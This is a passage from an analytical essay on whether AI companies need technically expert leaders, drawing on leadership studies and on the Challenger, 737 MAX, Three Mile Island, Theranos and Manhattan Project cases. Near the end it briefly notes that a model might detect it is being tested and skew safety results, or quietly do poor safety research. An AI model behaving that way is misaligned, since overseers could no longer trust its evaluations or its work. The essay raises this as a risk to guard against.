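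Over the full nine years, each extra point on a president's score was associated with 0.24 more top departments. The presidents of the ten universities that improved most had an average score of 9.6, compared with 3.1 for the ten that improved least. A gap of that size would predict about 1.6 extra top departments. The score also predicted improvement between 1992 and 1996, but not between 1996 and 2001. Goodall suggests that leaders need longer than five years to change a university, which is plausible but does not explain why four years was enough in the earlier period.

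Goodall also checked whether universities that did well in 1992 had more eminent presidents in 2001, and found no significant relationship. That weakens the objection about Harvard and Stanford. But a university whose governors have already decided to put research first may appoint a scholar as president and hire better researchers, and the president would get credit for the governors' plan. Goodall controlled for each university's income and each president's age and discipline, but she had no measure of such plans.

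Academic departments are probably closer to an AI laboratory, because their heads work directly with researchers. *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) studied 169 heads of 58 economics departments in the United States over 15 years. It measured each department's output by its share of the articles in 11 leading journals. When a new head's citations were one standard deviation higher, the department's output later rose by about half a standard deviation more. The number of papers the head had published made no difference once citations were taken into account. The benefit levelled off at about 9,100 citations, though only ten heads had more than that.

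Goodall and colleagues counted citations as of 2012, when all the heads had been in the post for years or had left it. A department's success may draw attention to its head's old papers, so some of the citations could be a result of the success they are supposed to predict. All the heads were economists, so the study compares more eminent researchers with less eminent ones and cannot show how a generalist would have done.

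### Basketball coaches

*Why Do Leaders Matter?*, by Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, compared professional basketball coaches who had played at the highest level with coaches who had not. It covered 68 head coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) from the 1996–97 season through 2002–03. Teams won 53.3% of their games under coaches who had played in the league's all-star game, 48.8% under other former NBA players, and 44.5% under coaches who had never played in the league.

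Those averages could mislead, because richer teams might hire both better players and more famous coaches. The authors therefore used a regression, a method that estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while holding others fixed. In slightly simplified notation it is

W = a₀ + a₁P + a₂C + b + u

W is the share of games a team wins in a season. P is what it pays its players compared with the rest of the league, a rough measure of how good they are. C is 1 if the coach was an all-star and 0 if not. The term b differs by team and covers whatever about the team stays the same from year to year, such as its arena. The term u covers everything else, including luck.

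The main coefficient, a₂, compares a team's seasons under former all-stars with its seasons under other coaches, after allowing for players' pay. It ranged from 0.059 to 0.114 across versions of the regression, some of which left out pay or the team term. That is roughly five to nine extra wins in an 82-game season.

The coefficient cannot show how the same team would have done in the same season under someone else. The term b removes lasting differences between teams but not changes within a team over time. If teams tend to hire former stars when the team is about to improve anyway, perhaps because a new owner has arrived or young players are maturing, a₂ will include that improvement.

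Goodall and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Teams that hired a former NBA player as coach had won about as often before the change as teams that hired someone who had never played in the league. Afterwards, winning percentages rose by 3 to 3.5 points on average under the former players and fell by 2.2 points under the others. The researchers also tried to isolate the part of playing ability that was unrelated to a team's prospects, using facts such as a coach's height and whether he was born in the team's state, and the estimated effect got larger. This method works only if those facts have no other connection with winning, which is hard to check.

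Later studies of the same league disagree. Zhou, He and Deng (2024), in *Why do leaders matter?*, re-estimated the equations with three decades of data and found that coaches who had been players did not win significantly more regular-season games, though they did better in the play-offs. *The longitudinal validity of performance-based promotion in the NBA* (2024) reports a "notable, yet weak" relationship between how well people performed as players and as coaches, and recommends that organisations reconsider promoting people for their performance. But *Where the stars still shine* finds that teams win more often under former all-stars, and attributes this to the example these coaches set and their skill at training players.

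Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers define an expert. Goodall and colleagues found stronger results for coaches who had been all-stars than for those who had only played in the league for a long time. Great players may have an advantage as coaches that ordinary former players don't have.

Even so, coaching suits an expert unusually well because much of the job is teaching. Goodall and colleagues cite a study of Pat Summitt, one of the most successful coaches in American college basketball, in which instruction made up 48% of the actions observers recorded. The head of an AI company with thousands of employees teaches very few of them how to train a model.

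### Formula One and the meaning of "core business"

Formula One teams look more like technology companies. They employ about 400 people on average, spend heavily on research and have to adapt to new technical rules every year. For *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment*, Goodall and Pogrebna (2014) collected the results of almost every car that raced from 1950 to 2011 and sorted the 141 team leaders by their earlier careers.

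| Leader's earlier career | Number of leaders | Cars that finished in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Racing driver | 35 | 17% |
| Mechanic | 31 | 16% |
| Manager in another industry | 42 | 12% |
| Engineer with a degree | 33 | 8% |

After controlling for team, circuit and year, teams led by former drivers still did better than those led by managers, while those led by mechanics no longer did. Ten years of racing experience in a leader, compared with none, raised the chance of a top-three finish by 16 percentage points, more than the average chance of 14%. The leader's racing experience even predicted results better than the driver's Formula One experience. The data cover more than 17,000 entries but only 35 leaders who were former drivers, and a few of them may account for much of the difference.

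As the last row shows, graduate engineers did worse than managers from unrelated businesses in the raw figures, although the difference was not significant after controlling for the team. Goodall and Pogrebna count this result as support for the theory because they consider racing, not building cars, the core business, and so class engineers as having little expert knowledge. But a Formula One team's main work could reasonably be defined as designing a fast car, in which case the same figures would count against the theory.

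The same difficulty arises with AI companies. If the core business is research, the theory suggests that leaders like Dario Amodei and Hassabis are well suited to run them. If it is building data centres or making products that a billion people want to use, someone else may be better suited. Goodall expects a leader's technical knowledge to matter less in organisations that produce several different things, as the largest AI companies increasingly do.

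### Doctors who run hospitals

The best-known figure in this literature is that hospital quality is about 25% higher when a doctor is in charge. It comes from *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011). The paper used the 2009 U.S. News & World Report rankings to identify the top 100 American hospitals in each of three fields, cancer, digestive disorders and heart care, and checked whether each chief executive had a medical degree. In all three fields, hospitals led by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale.

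Goodall's 2012 paper describes the 25% as a comparison with the average hospital, but the published averages for cancer do not quite fit. Hospitals run by doctors averaged 31.6 and those run by managers 23.6, so the doctors' hospitals scored about 34% higher than the managers' but only about 13% higher than the average for all 100. Whether the chief executive was a doctor accounted for about 9% of the variation in cancer scores.

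A selection effect could produce such a gap even if doctors were no better at running hospitals. In general,

observed gap = effect of the leader + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose that 20 of 100 hospitals are famous and score 55, and the other 80 score 21, whoever runs them. Famous hospitals can recruit eminent doctors, so doctors run 16 of the 20, but only 35 of the other 80. The average score under doctors is then

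(16 × 55 + 35 × 21) ÷ 51 = 31.7

and the average under managers is

(4 × 55 + 45 × 21) ÷ 49 = 23.8

The gap is 7.9 points, almost exactly what Goodall found for cancer, even though the leaders in this example make no difference. The numbers were chosen to give that result, so the example shows only that the real gap could arise this way. But the numbers are not far-fetched. Doctors ran 16 of the 21 hospitals on the magazine's honour roll for all-round excellence, compared with about 4% of all American hospitals.

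Goodall acknowledges the problem and says her results do not prove that doctors make better leaders. She adds that the pattern remained when she left out hospitals that appeared in more than one of the three lists, so those hospitals alone cannot explain it. She thinks it is telling that the hospitals with the widest choice of candidates so often choose doctors. It may be, but a prestigious hospital could also choose a doctor because its senior staff expect one.

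*Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals With Physician vs Nonphysician Chief Executive Officers* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) covered a much wider range of hospitals. It used a national patient survey for 1,759 of them and safety grades from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation, for 1,824. One of the four measures initially favoured doctors. The odds of a better rating for patients' willingness to recommend the hospital were 1.7 times as high with a doctor in charge. But 24% of the doctor-led hospitals in that sample were major teaching hospitals, compared with 5% of the others. Once the researchers adjusted for differences such as teaching status, ownership, size and region, none of the measures showed a statistically significant advantage for doctors.

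| Measure in 2019 | Odds of a better result under a doctor, compared with a non-doctor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients would recommend the hospital | 1.38 | 0.98 to 1.93 |
| Patients' overall rating | 0.97 | 0.69 to 1.37 |
| Safety grade, spring | 1.03 | 0.77 to 1.39 |
| Safety grade, autumn | 1.23 | 0.91 to 1.64 |

These results do not rule out the possibility that doctors make a difference. Only 131 of the hospitals in the patient survey had a doctor in charge, so the estimates are imprecise. The first interval includes both a large advantage and a very slight disadvantage. See and colleagues also had no information on how long each chief executive had been in the job, and a new one would have had little time to affect a hospital's results.

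The answer also seems to depend on how researchers measure quality. *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors Associated with Higher 2022–2023 US News and World Report Ranking* examined 546 institutions in the magazine's rankings and again found an advantage for those led by doctors, which had 1.59 times the odds of a higher rank. But *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact on the Academic Hospital Leapfrog Safety Grades?* found no significant difference in safety at academic hospitals, even when the chief executive had both a medical and a business degree. In 2009 the magazine's scores included a survey of doctors about each hospital's reputation, and having an eminent doctor as chief executive might help a hospital's reputation more than its safety.

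A review of earlier research, *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, is more favourable to doctors. All but one of the quality-of-care studies it covers found strong benefits from clinicians in leadership roles. It also cites evidence that doctors without proper management training may handle money less well than managers do.

Many of the favourable studies look at people other than chief executives. Goodall and Pogrebna cite Bloom and colleagues, who found that hospitals did better when more of their managers had clinical degrees, and Veronesi and colleagues, who found the same for clinicians on the board. For an AI company, these results would support putting researchers on the board and in senior management at least as much as making one of them chief executive.

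### When the best performers make worse managers

Companies often promote people for being good at their current job, though the next job may have little in common with it. The Peter Principle, which began as a joke, holds that people therefore rise until they reach a job they cannot do. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested this with salespeople in American companies. The best salespeople were more likely to be promoted, but among those who became managers, the ones who had been better at selling tended to have worse-performing teams.

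Selection matters here too, although this finding seems to contradict Goodall directly. Suppose a company has 100 salespeople, half of them strong sellers and half weak, and that half of each group would manage well. It promotes all 50 strong sellers as a reward, but only the 25 weak sellers who would plainly be good managers. Half of the promoted strong sellers then manage well, compared with all of the promoted weak sellers. The strong sellers do worse as a group because the company required more management talent of the weak sellers, even though selling ability made no one a worse manager.

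The finding is therefore better evidence about how companies choose managers than about how expertise affects them. It is still a useful warning for boards, because a company that gives the top job to its best researcher as a reward will probably overlook people who would lead it better.

The same kind of selection makes it hard to compare the leaders of AI companies. Someone who runs one without a research background has usually shown some other exceptional strength, such as raising money or spotting what customers want. Even if Altman does as well as a scientist, a typical generalist might not, and Altman himself might do better with a scientist's knowledge.

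Google's study of its own managers, Project Oxygen, looked for what distinguished the best from the worst. Technical skill made the resulting list of behaviours but came last, below such things as coaching people and listening to them. The study is often cited against expert leaders, but Google's managers were mostly technical people already, which would hide much of the value of technical skill. A study of professional basketball players might likewise find that height matters little, because nearly all of them are tall. Project Oxygen suggests that once managers know the work reasonably well, how they treat people matters more than knowing it even better. It cannot show how Google's engineers would fare under managers who had never written a program.

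Some researchers doubt that leaders make much difference. Janke, Propper and Sadun followed chief executives as they moved between public hospitals in England and found little evidence that changing the chief executive affected a hospital's performance. This may be because a large hospital depends on thousands of other people and English hospitals work under tight national rules and budgets.

Goodall and Pogrebna list studies in which chief executives account for between 4% and almost 40% of the differences in performance between firms. Goodall estimated that a leader's expert knowledge explains 15–20% of differences in performance. That looks high compared with her own results, which were 16% for British universities, about 9% for cancer hospitals and 7.5% for economics departments. If the lowest estimates for chief executives are right, their total effect is smaller than the effect Goodall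 attributes to expertise alone. These figures are shares of variation that a statistical model can predict, and they would include any selection effect that the model failed to remove.

The head of an AI company probably has more influence than the head of an English hospital. An AI company has fewer rules to follow, its founders often control it, and a single decision can commit tens of billions of dollars. The choice of leader therefore matters more, but that does not show which background the leader should have.

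### How far a surgeon resembles an AI researcher

A surgeon who runs a hospital and a researcher who runs an AI company both lead highly trained people who can easily find work elsewhere and may not respect an outsider. Both leaders need to recognise good work that is hard to measure, and a bad decision in either organisation can kill people. If expert leaders succeed because they have credibility and hire well, as Goodall suggests, those advantages should carry over fairly well from hospitals to AI companies.

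However, regulators, rather than a hospital's chief executive, normally decide whether a new drug is safe, and doctors decide how to treat each patient. The head of an AI company may have the final say on whether to release a model that nobody outside the company has approved. Technical knowledge could therefore be more useful to the head of an AI company than to a hospital's chief executive, and the weak results for hospitals may understate its value.

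However, an AI researcher's knowledge probably goes out of date faster than a basketball player's. Goodall and colleagues found that success as a player predicted success as a coach about 20 years later, but basketball is still much the same game. A chief executive who stopped doing research before OpenAI's mid-2023 results with reasoning models has never trained the kind of model that AI companies now sell. They would still know how experiments go wrong and how researchers think, but would have to learn about the newest methods from colleagues, as a generalist does.

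Medical training also prepares doctors for safety. Surgeons learn about infection, error and consent as they learn to operate, and can lose their licence if they ignore them. A doctor who runs a hospital therefore has years of practice at avoiding harm to patients. Field's survey suggests that a researcher who runs an AI company may have no comparable grounding in safety.

Goodall and her co-authors mostly measured success by how well organisations did at their core activity, such as publishing research, winning games or finishing races in the top three. An AI company that did well on a similar measure would produce more capable models sooner than its rivals, which could make the company safer or more dangerous. Leapfrog's hospital grades come closest to measuring whether a leader prevents harm, and See and colleagues detected no difference in those grades between hospitals run by doctors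 and hospitals run by managers.

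## Safety decisions at NASA, Boeing, Three Mile Island and Theranos

Accident investigators read the memos and question the people who took part, so their inquiries can sometimes show what a leader did with a particular warning. Averages across hundreds of hospitals cannot show this. In some of the few disasters that people often cite to argue that companies need technical leaders, the leaders who made the decision had plenty of technical training.

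### Challenger and the call on the eve of launch

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Since 1982 NASA had listed this seal as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and a lot of soot had blown past them.

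The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's events from participants' testimony. Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the boosters' O-ring seals, explained that cold rubber hardens and might move into place too slowly. He later compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Someone asked him to quantify the risk, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, still recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

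George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, said that he was "appalled" by this advice but that he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the joints. He argued that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules, and that Thiokol was proposing a new one on the eve of a launch. Under that rule, he said, the shuttle might not fly until April.

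Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice-presidents agreed to recommend a launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, and all seven people aboard died.

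The four vice-presidents who overruled the engineers all had technical backgrounds. Joe Kilminster, who read the new recommendation to NASA, had been a structural engineer and had worked on the boosters for 12 years. The four also had a technical argument. Tests had shown that an O-ring would still seal with a cut far deeper than the worst damage seen in flight. Those tests measured how much damage a ring could survive, but Boisjoly was worried about how quickly a cold ring would move. Two tests at 30°F had gone well, but neither used a real joint.

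Mason told the commission, "We listened to their reasons more than their intensity," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role*. Goldman also advises a novice to look at experts' arguments rather than their manner. But the engineers' intensity was evidence too, because their advice went against their employer's interests. The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned* reported that Thiokol's contract with NASA was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year and carried a $10 million penalty for a launch delay caused by the boosters. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

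Lund gave a different explanation for changing his mind. In the past, he said, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He did not notice the reversal until days later.

Nobody could have met that standard. The boosters had six such joints, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five had held on the day of the accident. No engineer can prove in advance that a launch with a one in ten chance of disaster will fail, because nine times out of ten it won't. Lund could have seen this without knowing anything about rubber. He had to notice which side was being asked for proof, and his engineering training did not help him notice this under pressure from a customer.

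### The flights left out of the comparison

The managers also mistakenly compared only the flights with O-ring damage. These had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and the managers saw no obvious pattern. The commission also included the flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

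If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have fallen at random among the 24. The chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Even so, the warm flight that had seemed to refute Boisjoly was one of only three damaged flights out of 20.

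Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blames the engineers for this. He argues that they had the information they needed, and that one clear graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers did not have the launch temperatures of all the flights, although they had tried to get them. They add that Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and tracks the wrong kind of damage. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph without the missing temperatures.

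The graph might not have persuaded the managers anyway. But somebody on the call could have asked how many warm flights had come back with no damage. Thinking of that question takes some training in statistics, but not expertise in rocketry. Executives who know little about machine learning could ask a similar question when they see a list of tests in which a model misbehaved.

### The officials who never heard

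The officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, decided not to pass it on to the shuttle programme's managers. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his level. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, later told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that if they had known, "we wouldn't have launched".

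Thomas said this after the accident, when it was easy to be sure. If he was right, NASA's most senior officials were willing to take the engineers' advice but never received it. More technical knowledge would have helped them only if it had led them to ask about the O-ring seals. They had some reason to ask, because NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on O-ring damage the previous August. However, Aldrich testified that those discussions had bypassed his office.

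The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on the Challenger disaster expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules. She decided that the actions she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says engineers examined the boosters after each flight, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

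According to the commission's evidence, the joint's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When it did, engineers measured the erosion, tested how much a ring could lose and still seal, and treated the difference as a safety margin. At one stage, they predicted erosion of at most 90 thousandths of an inch and had shown that a ring could seal after losing 95, a margin of about 5%. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking the problem, although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who had proposed this to his project director a few days earlier, told the commission's chairman that he had done so "because I was asked to do it."

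If Vaughan is right, technical expertise can make this process easier, because only an expert can give a convincing reason to tolerate the latest damage. But not every expert came to accept the risk. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began an October 1985 report with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the seals. There is also some evidence that managers did break rules. Aldrich testified that the discussions that bypassed him did not follow NASA's documented reporting channels.

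NASA still had plenty of engineers in 2003, when it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam damaged the shuttle's wing during launch. Vaughan worked with the board that investigated the accident, and the board's findings were similar to those on Challenger.

### Two chief executives and the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX programme in 2011 under Jim McNerney, who had a Harvard business degree and had held senior posts at General Electric and 3M. Airbus was winning orders for a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing could respond sooner by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, than by developing a new aircraft. Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would need little extra training.

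Dennis Muilenburg, an aerospace engineer who had joined Boeing as an intern, became chief executive in 2015. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

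The new engines had changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On both flights, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the crew lost control. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

Some of Boeing's specialists had seen signs of problems with MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. AirInsight (2020), summarising a congressional investigation, wrote that Boeing dismissed such concerns or addressed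 them inadequately.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" as well as managers' lack of openness and very weak oversight by the FAA. The investigation therefore does not support a simple contrast between good engineers and bad managers. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but politics does not easily explain its criticism of the engineers.

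McNerney chose a plan that made any change expensive if it required more pilot training. An engineer might have better foreseen how that would affect the design, but the plan could still have produced a safe aircraft if MCAS had compared two sensors, as Boeing's later version does. Muilenburg had to decide what to do after the first crash, when Boeing already knew that a bad sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The company reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and began to change the software, but it continued to say the aircraft was safe, and airlines kept flying it until the second crash.

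Muilenburg's training should have been most useful in those five months. But the worst mistaken assumption was about how quickly a frightened crew would recognise a fault nobody had told them about, and an aerospace engineering degree teaches little about that. Technical leaders can also miss technical facts. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme, told House investigators he had approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor.

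Two chief executives of one company are too few for a fair test. Muilenburg inherited McNerney's aircraft and his promises to customers, and nobody knows what McNerney would have done after the Lion Air crash. But Boeing's case shows that putting an engineer in charge is not enough to make a company listen to its engineers.

### Three Mile Island and Admiral Rickover

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room led operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation reached the public.

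The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the companies lacked expertise at several levels. A subsidiary of the plant's owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), was responsible for the design but admitted that it lacked the staff or expertise for parts of the job. It handed the finished plant to another subsidiary, Metropolitan Edison, which did not know enough to run or maintain it properly. Responsibility for management decisions was divided among the plant, Metropolitan Edison and GPU.

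Metropolitan Edison also had a poor system for learning from other plants. Technical analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports, and nobody had trained them to do it. Summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the training department held only one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. This is good evidence that some staff needed to know more, but weaker evidence that the person at the top did. GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, had spent much of his career at a company that designed nuclear reactors.

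Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, knew what the operators didn't but failed to act on it. A similar incident had occurred at another of its reactors in 1977, and 13 months before the accident one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The warning "fell between the cracks", and the commission thought that acting on it could have prevented the accident. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at the company's reactors, and it had not told its customers.

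Outside checks did not make up for this. Time's *Energy* reported that Metropolitan Edison's training programme met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards, but that Kemeny's commission called those standards "shallow". A regulator can certify that a company follows the rules without finding out whether its operators understand the reactor.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had built up the US Navy's nuclear fleet, testified to Congress two months after the Three Mile Island accident. In Rickover (1979), *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, he declined to judge the accident before all the facts were in, but he attacked the idea that someone with a management degree could run any technical programme, which he considered as valid as the old belief that the world is flat. He said the job required "infinite attention to the technical details", which only a person who understood those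 details and their implications could give. He chose good engineers and made them into managers.

As an example of such a decision, Rickover said people often pressed him to reduce the radiation shielding on submarines. Removing 100 tons would have made a typical submarine only 2% lighter but exposed the crew to ten times as much radiation. A generalist given those two figures could also have refused. But Rickover argued that a leader who does not know the work may never ask for them, or may accept a vague assurance that the crew will be fine.

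He was responsible for 153 reactors, and by his account the Navy's ships had run their reactors for a total of more than 1,800 years without a reactor accident. It is unclear how much of this record came from his own expertise, because he also had a conservative design, carefully chosen operators who trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship, and no need to sell electricity at a profit.

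Rickover warned Congress against singling out one part of his programme as the key to its success. He insisted that one identifiable person must be responsible for the whole programme, that specially trained people must audit it often, and that leaders must resist hoping for the best when the evidence is bad. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an advisory committee also independently reviewed the safety of his ships. His account strongly supports having technical leaders, but he also wanted outside checks on them.

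His testimony also bears on which expertise a leader needs. In the early years, he said, nearly all the supposed experts thought nuclear power was a physics problem, but he saw that it was almost entirely an engineering one. A brilliant nuclear physicist might therefore have been the wrong person to run the programme. Similarly, a brilliant machine-learning researcher could be the wrong person to run an AI company whose hardest problem is safety.

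### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, and soon left Stanford, where she had been studying chemical engineering. The company said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, but it used its own device for only about a dozen types of patient test and ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines. Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, who oversaw the laboratory, came from the software business.

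Theranos's board was full of famous people, including the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. It had some medical expertise, although critics often say it had none. Bill Frist, a former senator, had been a heart surgeon, and William Foege, who joined later, was an epidemiologist. But no director had made a career in laboratory testing, and eminence in surgery or public health does not qualify a person to judge a new blood analyser.

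Several people who did understand laboratories objected. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, testified that he had warned Holmes before the 2013 public launch that the tests were not ready. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, took his concerns about the results to his grandfather George, who believed Holmes instead. After Rosendorff left, Theranos formally met the legal requirement for a qualified director by appointing Balwani's dermatologist, who testified that he had visited the laboratory only about twice.

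Government inspectors found serious problems in Theranos's laboratory in 2015, and the company later threw out two years of results from its device. At her trial, Holmes admitted adding drug companies' logos to reports those companies had not written. In January 2022 the jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

Theranos is weak evidence about expertise because the case involved fraud. If Holmes knew that the device did not work, a doctorate in biochemistry would not have made her honest, and might have helped her deceive people for longer. Her defence was that she had believed encouraging reports from her scientists. This may be partly true, since a founder who cannot judge the science may first fool herself and start hiding the failures later. But it does not explain why she put drug companies' logos on Theranos's own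 reports.

The Theranos case is more informative about the company's directors and investors. Venture capital firms that specialise in medicine mostly stayed away, and much of the money came from wealthy families. The directors seem to have lacked suspicion as much as medical knowledge, since even a director without medical training could have asked an independent laboratory to test blood from the same patients and compare the results.

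### How an AI release differs

In each of these cases, someone who understood the danger spotted it in advance, but the organisation did not act in time. The leaders ranged from career engineers to a university dropout, so a technical background at the top does not guarantee safety. It may still make disasters less common, but studying only disasters can't show whether it does, because nobody holds an inquiry when a technically trained leader spots a flaw and delays a launch, or when a generalist delays one on the engineers' advice. The managers who looked only at flights with damaged O-rings made the same mistake of leaving out the successes.

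The leaders in these cases also had better ways to judge safety than the head of an AI company does. Thiokol's engineers could cool a piece of rubber and measure how fast it sprang back. Aviation, nuclear power and medical testing all had regulators, and standards based on earlier failures. Companies sometimes met those standards without being safe, but critics at least had specific requirements to cite. AI developers have few agreed tests for whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the existing tests can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested.

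Mulloy objected on the eve of the launch that no rule covered the temperature of the joints. An AI company will often be in that position, because its staff may find worrying behaviour that its safety framework does not mention. The leader then has to decide whether the lack of a rule counts for or against release, which takes more knowledge than applying an established standard. A company can make that decision easier by agreeing in advance that those who want to release a model must show that it is safe enough, rather than requiring objectors to prove that it will cause harm.

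Some AI failures may also be harder to recognise afterwards. Challenger's failure was obvious, and investigators traced the cause within months. If a model gives criminals slightly better advice, or does poor work on safety research without anyone noticing, the company may never connect the harm with its decision to release the model. It could then treat each release without a visible disaster as evidence that its tests are good enough, much as NASA did when shuttles returned safely.

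## Research decisions at Los Alamos, Apollo and Intel

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb, was an army engineer with no training in nuclear physics. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the Apollo programme, was a lawyer and budget official. Both had to settle technical questions on which specialists disagreed, and both projects succeeded. The chip company Intel has had both engineers and non-engineers as chief executive, and has made good and bad decisions under each.

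### Groves, Oppenheimer and the plutonium bomb

Groves took over the bomb project in September 1942. In an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, he recalled watching modern physicists at a blackboard for the first time and finding their figures "very hard to follow". He was willing to assume, as they did, that plutonium and uranium bombs "would have the same properties", an assumption that later proved badly wrong.

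Groves could still ask useful questions. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he says he asked the physicists how accurately they knew how much material a bomb would need. They said to within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Anyone who has to build a factory needs to know how far off an estimate might be, so this was a good use of referred expertise.

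Groves's choice of Robert Oppenheimer to direct the Los Alamos laboratory was perhaps his most controversial decision, according to the Department of Energy's *Leslie R. Groves*. Oppenheimer was a theorist with left-wing associations and almost no administrative experience. He had not won a Nobel Prize, although some of the scientists he would direct had. Groves wrote that nobody he spoke to showed "any great enthusiasm" for Oppenheimer, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025). But the Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that Groves wanted someone with a broad knowledge of physics rather than a specialist, and the Nuclear Museum says the selection committee could not find a better candidate.

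The laboratory at first planned to use a gun design for both materials, which would fire one piece into another to start the chain reaction. In April 1943 the physicist Seth Neddermeyer proposed implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a sphere of the material from all sides. Oppenheimer agreed to a small programme, as Sciencemadness' *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'* describes. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, gave it low priority because the gun seemed simpler. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann argued that a faster implosion would work with less material and lower-purity plutonium. The idea excited Oppenheimer, and he assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to work on it.

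The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor would contain some plutonium-240. According to the Department of Energy, the physicist Emilio Segrè found that this form splits spontaneously and gives off extra neutrons. With too many stray neutrons, the two pieces of plutonium in a gun-type bomb would start to react and melt before they came together. Measurements on plutonium from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the project gave up the plutonium gun.

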